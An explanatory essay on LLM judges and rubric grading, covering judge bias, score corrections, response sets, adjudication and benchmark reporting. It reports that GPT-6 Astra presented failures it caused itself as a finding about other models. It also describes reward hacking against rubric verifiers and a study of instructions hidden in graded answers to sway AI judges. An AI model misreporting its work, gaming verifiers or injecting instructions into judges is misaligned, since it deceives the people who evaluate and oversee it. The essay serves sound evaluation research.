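*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so he could check each estimate against the truth. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

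| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled the error. The judges' J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Favouritism towards a related model can't explain this, because a judge from the Gemma family also underrated Gemma. Using separate error rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals in brackets are too wide for the estimates to be useful.

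PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human grades for each model and adjusts them using the difference between the judge's average on the answers that people graded and its average on the rest. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is weaker, so a very poor judge leaves the estimate close to the human one. PPI++ was the only method here that correctly put Gemma ahead, although it made Gemma's lead about three times too large.

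In mathematics, the judges' error rates looked similar for the two models and the true gap was 0.3 points. Qwen still led by 4.6 points in one judge's raw scores and 3.8 in the other's, and both differences were statistically significant. These were small models answering exam questions, so the errors may differ in size for professional reviews. But leading systems are often only a few points apart, so an error of this size could easily change their order.

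Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing judge-based scores state whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many human grades the correction used and whether all the systems shared those grades. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals. If J is low or differs clearly between systems, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

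### What the true rate means when professionals differ

Every formula so far assumes that each review either deserves to pass or doesn't. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating human verdicts as the truth and supposing that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. They suggest that where people systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements.

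The choice of target can determine which system ranks first, even if every lawyer applies their own standard without error. Suppose three lawyers each read 100 reviews from Systems S and T.

| | System S | System T |
|---|---|---|
| All three lawyers accept | 50 | 60 |
| Two accept | 20 | 0 |
| One accepts | 0 | 20 |
| None accepts | 30 | 20 |
| Pass rate if a majority decides | 70% | 60% |
| Average of the three lawyers' pass rates | 63.3% | 66.7% |

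System S ranks higher when a review passes if most of the lawyers accept it, but System T ranks higher on the average share of lawyers who accept each review. The majority rate suits a firm that settles such questions by vote. The average suits a client who will send the review to one of these lawyers without knowing which, because it gives the chance that the lawyer will accept the review. An evaluator could also choose one standard, such as that of a lawyer acting for a risk-averse buyer, and count only the reviews that meet it.

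A judge's sensitivity and specificity also depend on this choice of standard. A judge that reproduced every majority verdict would need no correction under the majority standard, but it would rank the wrong system first for the client who gets one lawyer at random. Correction moves a score towards the standard used to label the calibration set, so those labels have to come from the people whose verdicts matter for the decision.

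Mistakes in the human grades also carry over to an automated judge calibrated on them. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, and a judge calibrated on their verdicts would reproduce both their standards and any errors.

### A tie on benchmarks and a gap by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives AI models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

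Those two models were also close on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra scored 166 and Fable scored 164 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Their successors roughly tied on the index too. But when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

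The gap shows that two models can tie on benchmarks yet differ greatly in how well they meet one employer's standard. It doesn't show that automated graders favoured Astra, because the index and the hand-graded test differ in their tasks as well as their grading. By contrast, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but call it bad at software engineering.

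Chance could also account for part of the gap. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 17 points. To isolate the effect of the grader, Epoch's staff and an automated judge would have to grade the same work with the same rubric.

Hand grading also doesn't make the percentage of rubric items met easy to interpret. Hong and colleagues describe a score of 65% as a failed task because they would reject or revise every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A mistake like that can spoil a report that meets most of the other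 rubric items.

The choice of tasks affects the average too. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing the task keeps the test difficult but lowers the average, so averages from before and after such a change aren't directly comparable.

### Professionals' work under an AI judge

In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reversed Epoch's test by having AI judges grade work by professionals. The benchmark covers 20 tasks from 20 financial occupations, each with a real document by someone in that occupation. Four LLM judges from different model families each scored these documents three times, and did the same for the work of three AI agents. The published scores are averages of all their verdicts.

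| | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Tasks with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 | 8 |
| Codex | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 | 3 |
| Qoder | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 | 7 |

The intervals overlap heavily, and Wang and colleagues call the ranking descriptive rather than statistically significant. Claude Code has the lowest average but ranked first on more tasks than the other two agents combined, so the order of the agents depends on how the results are summarised. Because everyone did the same 20 tasks, an interval for the difference on each task would be more informative than four separate intervals.

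The professionals' lead over Codex is small enough that different grading errors on human and AI work could easily account for it. If about 30% of the criteria are unmet, and the judges wrongly pass unmet criteria 11 percentage points more often for one group, that group's score rises by about 3.3 points, nearly all of that lead. Krumdick and colleagues found that their judge gave AI spreadsheets higher scores than people did, but nobody has measured whether these four judges are more lenient on AI work than on human work.

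The four judges agreed well with one another (kappa 0.76), and Wang and colleagues found no material sign that the judges favoured models from their own families. All four could still share the same error. The paper acknowledges that no independent practitioners graded the work, so the 26 points the professionals lost could reflect weaknesses in their documents, criteria that working professionals don't consider necessary, or mistakes by the judges.

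Wang and colleagues had one rubric for each task, based partly on the professional's own document, and another for each occupation, based on other documents of the same type. They used the occupation rubric for the comparison because the professional would almost automatically win under the task rubric.

### From rubric verdicts to training rewards

Developers use the same scores to train models. In *RubricArmor* (2026), an LLM verifier gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Training then adjusts the model to maximise its average reward. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same task. The training program then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

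Many rubrics also weight the criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1, and uses the score both to rank models and to reward them. With these weights, the invented contract review that misses the change-of-control clause would score 0.75, and the one that finds it would score 0.60. If the clause really is critical, training on these scores would make the worse kind of review more common.

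The formula for pass rates also shows what grading errors do to a reward. If the verifier makes the same errors on every answer and all criteria have equal weight, then on average:

reward = (1 − Sp) + J × true share of criteria met

A better answer still earns a higher reward on average, but a J below 1 shrinks the difference. A single comparison may reward the wrong answer, but such mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers. Random error therefore slows learning but doesn't change what the model learns to do. With a J of 0.7, the model needs roughly twice as many answers to get an equally clear signal, for the same reason that the benchmark earlier needed twice as many reviews.

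Systematic error changes the direction of training. Suppose a model can write reviews in two styles, M and N. M meets 60% of the criteria. N meets 55% and leaves more out, but the verifier often fails to detect omissions. With the error rates from the opening example, M earns an average reward of 0.62 and N earns 0.6525. Training then shifts the model towards N, so its reward rises while its reviews get worse. An error that would affect only one result in a ranking pushes the model the same way at every training step.

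Some verifier errors that look random in a table of results are systematic in training. If a verifier misapplies a particular criterion in the same way every time, the model gets the same wrong reward whenever it trains on that task. Averaging repeated runs of the verifier wouldn't help, because every run would contain the same mistake.

### Grading the trained model with another judge

A rising reward from the training judge is weak evidence of better work, since the increase could come from real improvement or from the judge's systematic errors. Grading the trained model's work with a different judge can help separate the two.

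*Autorubric* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 320 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Judging for the fifty training steps cost about $12. They then generated new answers from the original model and from a version partway through training, and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. Its grades pointed in the same direction as the training judge's, but the researchers call the result inconclusive. Both the answers and the judge had changed, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the gain depended on the original judge.

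Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on rubrics that their system had generated, then tested it on HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors. It scored 4.5% higher than the same model trained on rubrics from the strongest rival generator. This is better evidence than a higher score on the training rubric, because the model had to meet criteria that someone else had written. However, the test compared two rubric generators, so it doesn't show how much rubric training improved the model overall. It also doesn't show whether doctors would prefer the model's answers.

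*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier warnings that the gains a model makes by grading its own work may not carry over to a stronger judge. It also cites concerns that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the model changes. A rubric written for weak answers may have few criteria that separate good answers from excellent ones, or none for faults that first appear during training.

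A cleaner experiment would have the training judge, a different judge and professionals all grade the same answers, some saved from before training and some from after, without knowing which were which. If scores rose ten points under the training judge and three under the professionals, using the same rubric, the seven-point difference would come from how they graded, because they graded the same answers.

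## Ways to score work that experts grade differently

Changing the judge doesn't settle whose standard a score should follow. Averaging grades from more professionals doesn't resolve principled disagreement, and a statistical correction only moves the score towards the standard reflected in the human labels. Other remedies change what graders record, how designers repair a rubric and who decides disputed cases.

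### Recording every reasonable verdict

Grading forms usually make experts choose one verdict even when they would accept two. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *forced choice*. They propose letting graders mark every verdict they find reasonable, and they call the marked verdicts a *response set*. For a yes-or-no criterion, the response set can be only "met", only "unmet", or both.

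Suppose 100 lawyers check whether a contract review "adequately addresses" the low cap on damages. The review explains the risk but proposes no new figure. Twenty lawyers would accept only the grade "met", 50 would accept only "unmet" and 30 would accept either. These proportions match an illustration by Guerdan and colleagues.

If those 30 split evenly under forced choice, 35 lawyers answer "met" and 65 answer "unmet". The response sets show that 50 lawyers accept "met" and 80 accept "unmet", counting the 30 who accept both in each figure. The majority verdict is "unmet", although half the lawyers would have accepted "met".

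Nobody can work out the response sets from the forced choices. The same 35 to 65 split would appear if no lawyer accepted both verdicts, or if 70 accepted both and 30 accepted only "unmet". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced choices are enough only when the instructions tell graders what to do if several verdicts seem reasonable, such as choose a clearly defined "maybe".

The missing information can lead a benchmark to choose the wrong judge. An LLM judge can also return response sets, and running it repeatedly gives percentages to compare with the lawyers':

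| Grader | Forced choice: "met" | Forced choice: "unmet" | Accepts "met" | Accepts "unmet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 35% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge P | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge Q | 35% | 65% | 35% | 65% |

Judge P has the same response sets as the lawyers but always answers "met" when both verdicts are reasonable. Judge Q never accepts both verdicts. Under forced choice, Q matches the lawyers perfectly and P has a squared error of 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. With response sets, the two errors are swapped. If the benchmark gives credit whenever at least 40% of graders accept "met", the review would get credit based on the lawyers' or Judge P's grades, but not Judge Q's.

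Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 tasks with nine commercial LLMs as judges. The tasks included rating the fluency and factual consistency of summaries and the toxicity of comments. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on the toxicity task and Mistral Small seventh, while response sets ranked Mistral Small first.

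However, the human response sets were simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied the share of people who chose the negative verdict but would also have accepted the positive one. Ordinary agreement measures led to worse choices of judge even when this share was small. A better measure, which compares the full distribution of forced choices, did nearly as well as response sets until the share reached about 20% to 30%. In the contract example, the share is 15 of 65, or 23%. The 31% is therefore a worst case under assumed human views, and none of the tasks was a professional review.

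Response sets help most when a rubric has several reasonable readings and graders can see more than one of them. They don't resolve disagreements between people who each accept only one verdict. The psychiatrist who required AI replies to include an explicit disclaimer might still have rejected every reply without one. Marking several verdicts also takes more thought, and some graders may mark both to avoid a difficult decision. To limit the extra work, evaluators can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

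### Repairing the verifier or the rubric

Some disagreements come from mistakes that designers can fix. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find and fix them in a benchmark of 100 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and slides. A model drafts each rubric, experts revise it, and a coding agent turns the criteria into a program that checks the finished files. Experts then score files themselves and compare their scores with the program's, item by item. The team revises the rubric and the program and repeats the comparison until the scores are close enough.

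Comparing scores item by item matters because errors can cancel out in a total. A program that wrongly awards three points for one item and wrongly withholds three for another would match the expert's total.

Each cause of a mismatch needs its own repair. Suppose a criterion requires a contract review to propose a higher cap on damages, and the program looks for a dollar amount:

- A review proposes "twice the annual fees", and the program marks the criterion as unmet. The program is wrong and needs to recognise caps expressed in other ways.
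- A review mentions a higher figure as one option without recommending it. If the rubric doesn't say whether that counts, its author needs to decide and rewrite the criterion.
- An expert credits a sentence in one review and rejects the same sentence in another, although nothing else differs. The expert needs to regrade both, and the rubric and program can stay as they are.

Rewriting a criterion won't help if its wording was already clear. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this problem in training rewards. One criterion required an answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, and one answer argued for overriding the refusal. In the cases the researchers inspected, judges gave very different rewards despite explicit criteria, because some applied them more strictly than others.

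A repair can also increase agreement without improving measurement. Suppose a lawyer credits a review that recommends removing the cap, but the program withholds credit because it finds no figure. Changing the program to accept this advice would make them agree, and so would narrowing the criterion to "names a figure" and telling the lawyer to follow it. The second repair only trains the lawyer to grade like the program, and it penalises advice that may serve the client better.

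A repair to the verifier improves measurement when it is based on what the client needs rather than on what the program can detect. To check this, evaluators need new work and experts who took no part in the repairs. Some of these experts should grade by their own standards, without the rubric. If the verifier agrees with the experts who helped to repair it but not with the new ones, the first group may have learned to grade the way the verifier does. Agreement on the files used for repairs is weak evidence, because the team kept making changes until the scores matched.

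Evaluators can test the rubric's coverage in a similar way. For *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, project maintainers supplied criteria independently. On 21 items, the benchmark's rubrics covered 89.2% of those criteria, weighted by priority. *RubricCraft* (2026) compares repaired and unrepaired spreadsheet rubrics. Its stand-in for human verdicts is a program that checks cells against reference workbooks. Some of those workbooks contain errors, so the comparison doesn't measure the rubrics' accuracy directly.

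Before the cycle began, Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements that they couldn't evaluate reliably, which left less room for legitimate disagreement. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it also makes the benchmark less informative about work that calls for judgement.

The human results also show why the total score should be compared with professional judgement, even if the scores on individual items already agree with it. Workers' files had to pass a senior expert's quality check, after revision if necessary. Yet the highest-scoring human file for each task averaged 27.8 out of 100, and 29% of these files scored zero. The low scores may be fair, since the expert didn't check every detail and a single failed usability check reduces a file's score to zero. But a client might still find some of those files useful.

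The cycle takes a lot of expert time at the start. Afterwards, the program is cheap to run and its scores don't change when a company updates an LLM judge.

### Second graders, adjudicators and the spread of scores

Human grading needs quality checks too. In *independent double grading*, two professionals grade the same work without seeing each other's grades. *Adjudication* then settles some or all of their disagreements. Nagl notes that the new US NextGen bar exam uses both for written answers. He also cites research in which the second person to grade a piece of work agreed more with the first grade when they could see it, so agreement is better evidence when the grades are independent.

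Adjudication rules vary. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from LLMs, both authors scored all 4,134 responses. When their scores differed by two or more points on any dimension, they discussed the difference, then recorded their reasons and a final score, which could be either original score or a new one. They didn't adjudicate one-point gaps but tracked them for patterns that could show one grader was consistently stricter.

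*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on physics research, uses an adjudicator only for disagreements that remain after a targeted review and could affect a result or its fairness. The adjudicator receives the disputed question, the evidence and the earlier assessment. The procedure prohibits averaging the grades and requires a record of any remaining uncertainty. Limiting adjudication to these disagreements saves time, but seeing the earlier assessment could influence the adjudicator.

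Adjudication works well when somebody made a mistake, such as overlooking a requirement, as raters often did in Shi and colleagues' study of patches. When professionals have different defensible standards, adjudicating means choosing one standard, which can hide the other.

The ten lawyers who split evenly over Systems X and Y show how this happens. If an evaluator picks two of them at random, the two agree 44% of the time (4/9), and nobody calls an adjudicator. In the other 56% of cases, the result depends on the adjudicator's view. Either way, the final score doesn't show that the lawyers were evenly divided.

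As with the bankers' consensus, a verifier's agreement with an adjudicated result doesn't show how often it agrees with individual people. The judge in *DoGBench* matched the adjudicated human verdict on 310 of 330 criteria (93.9%). But one of the paper's authors had settled the disagreements, and the paper says this isn't blinded agreement between two humans. Agreement between the original graders before any discussion would show how difficult the criteria were to apply.

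Evaluators can show how much experts disagree by reporting the spread of their scores. If Systems X and Y both average 6, "five of ten lawyers prefer X" is more informative than the two averages. For numerical grades, evaluators can publish the standard deviation and the number of graders.

The main drawback is the human time required. Having ten lawyers grade 100 reviews takes 1,000 gradings. Double grading takes 200, plus about 56 adjudications if the lawyers split as evenly on every review as they do on X and Y. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers considered human evaluation problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it requires.

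A reasonable compromise is to have two graders score every piece of work, then give a larger panel the pieces they disagree on plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because two graders may happen to agree on work that would divide a larger group.

### Nagl's trustworthy rubric judge

Nagl's proposed system for grading law exams, the *trustworthy rubric judge*, combines several of these methods. An LLM proposes verdicts, and seven safeguards control how people and other programs use them.

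| Safeguard | How it works | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric that credits arguments | An expert writes or approves small criteria and separate paths for defensible alternatives, and a program adds up the points | Whether the judge handles alternative legal solutions correctly |
| Evidence for each credit | The judge quotes the relevant passage, and a program checks that it appears in the answer | Whether the passage actually meets the criterion |
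| Probes before use | The judge grades answers with known results, including empty, padded and manipulated ones | Whether the judge resists new forms of manipulation |
| Repeated runs | Evaluators measure how scores vary between runs, rubric versions and judges | Whether consistent scores are also correct |
| Calibration | Evaluators compare the judge with experts who graded blind and independently | Whether the results carry over to new tasks and models |
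| Escalation | Unforeseen answers, contradictions, failed checks and grades near the pass mark go to a human | Whether the human catches a confident but wrong verdict |
| Documentation and data protection | A log records the rubric, model, prompts, evidence and every human change, with rules for handling personal data | What privacy rules a particular exam requires |

The probes matter because a candidate can hide instructions to the judge inside an answer. Such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across the rubric-based graders in one study that Nagl cites. Other probes make controlled changes to a real answer. For example, padding the answer shouldn't raise its score, but removing a decisive reason should lower it. An answer that reaches a defensible conclusion by another route shouldn't lose credit.

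Evaluators can calibrate an AI judge by improving its instructions so that it applies the criteria correctly, or by adjusting the criteria's weights until the totals match human grades. Only the second method changes the standard, so an expert should review and approve the new weights. Evaluators also need to recalibrate after a model update. Nagl cites updates that changed a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

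Human review is meant to protect good answers that the rubric's author didn't expect. Suppose a contract rubric has one path for raising the cap on damages and another for removing it, but the AI being scored recommends insurance instead. The judge should send that answer to a lawyer rather than mark it wrong. But the judge may confidently treat the unfamiliar advice as a mistake, so Nagl recommends flagging answers for human review based on more than the judge's confidence.

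In an exam, Nagl would have the examiner read every answer and form a view before seeing the judge's proposal. This would be hard to do for a large benchmark. Vals AI's comparison of 44 models on 120 tasks would produce 5,280 memos if each model attempted each task once. At the 4.73 minutes that lawyers typically took to score an answer in *JudgmentBench*, grading them all would take about 416 hours. If only 10% were flagged for people to check, that would take about 42 hours, but the share may need to be much higher. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of items for the results to reach human accuracy, which would take about 291 hours here.

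Sending only flagged answers to people could also distort a ranking. If lawyers grade more generously than the judge, a system that often gives unusual advice would gain simply because lawyers see more of its work. To help measure this effect, the same lawyers could grade a random sample of each system's unflagged answers without knowing which system wrote them. This would also catch some confident mistakes.

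Research supports the individual safeguards to varying degrees, but nobody has tested the full combination or how it handles alternative solutions and follow-on errors. It is also unknown whether examiners would notice the judge's confident mistakes. Nagl considers rubric judges suitable for benchmarks and practice feedback if experts write the rubrics and evaluators validate the judges against legal experts. In exams that count, he supports using them only to assist examiners. Nagl works on rubric judges himself and acknowledges that this may affect his reading of the evidence.

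### One published standard

One objection to this flexibility is that a benchmark needs a single standard. If developers could choose their graders, each would choose the ones who liked its system. Scores from different months would also be hard to compare, and a rubric that accepted every answer might no longer distinguish good work from bad.

The objection is a good reason to fix the rules in advance, but the chosen standard doesn't have to be the only defensible one. Similarly, Nagl explains that German examination law lets examiners set their own standards but requires them to apply those standards equally to every answer to the same task. If an examiner finds a fault in the rubric partway through grading, Nagl recommends publishing a new version internally and regrading every affected answer.

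A benchmark can likewise state that it grades contract reviews for a cautious buyer, then report separately on the criteria that experts dispute. Suppose 80 of its 100 criteria are settled and 20 are contested:

| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Settled criteria met | 68 of 80 | 62 of 80 |
| Contested criteria met | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total | 76 | 78 |

System E leads because its reviews follow the rubric author's standard more often on the contested criteria. That helps a client who shares this standard, but for a client who would reverse every contested verdict, System D would lead 80 to 66.

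Independent experts should decide which criteria are contested before they see the systems' results. Response sets, in which each expert marks every verdict they would accept, can help because they distinguish a lawyer who would accept either verdict from one who would accept only one. The evaluator also needs to publish the rule for calling a criterion contested, since changing it afterwards could change the apparent winner.

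Deleting the contested criteria would make the ranking look more certain but could remove the hardest parts of the job. In *Autorubric*, the disagreement rate was 27.9% for criteria that required critical analysis and 14% to 15% for criteria about listing points or depth. A benchmark that kept only the criteria that are easy to agree on would probably test less critical analysis. Removing disputed items could also hide serious risks, such as those in the replies about suicidal thoughts that the psychiatrists disagreed about.

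### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers need enough information to tell whose standard a score reflects and how much the result depends on it. A report should include:

- the graders' professional background, how many people graded each piece of work, whether they could see other verdicts, and whether they helped to build the benchmark
- the intended user, the rubric, weights and pass mark, the alternatives it accepts, and any changes after grading began
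- agreement between the original graders before discussion, with the counts behind it, for individual criteria and whole answers
- the number of disputes, the rule for adjudicating them, who made the final decision, and what remained unresolved
- the verifier's exact version and instructions, and its error rates for each AI system on work that played no part in its repair or calibration
- results on settled and contested criteria, with the uncertainty in each comparison

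Publishing every grader's original verdict would be especially useful because readers could apply another standard or calculate a different agreement statistic. A benchmark that keeps its tasks secret so that AI systems can't train on them can still publish these verdicts, with anonymous labels for tasks and graders.
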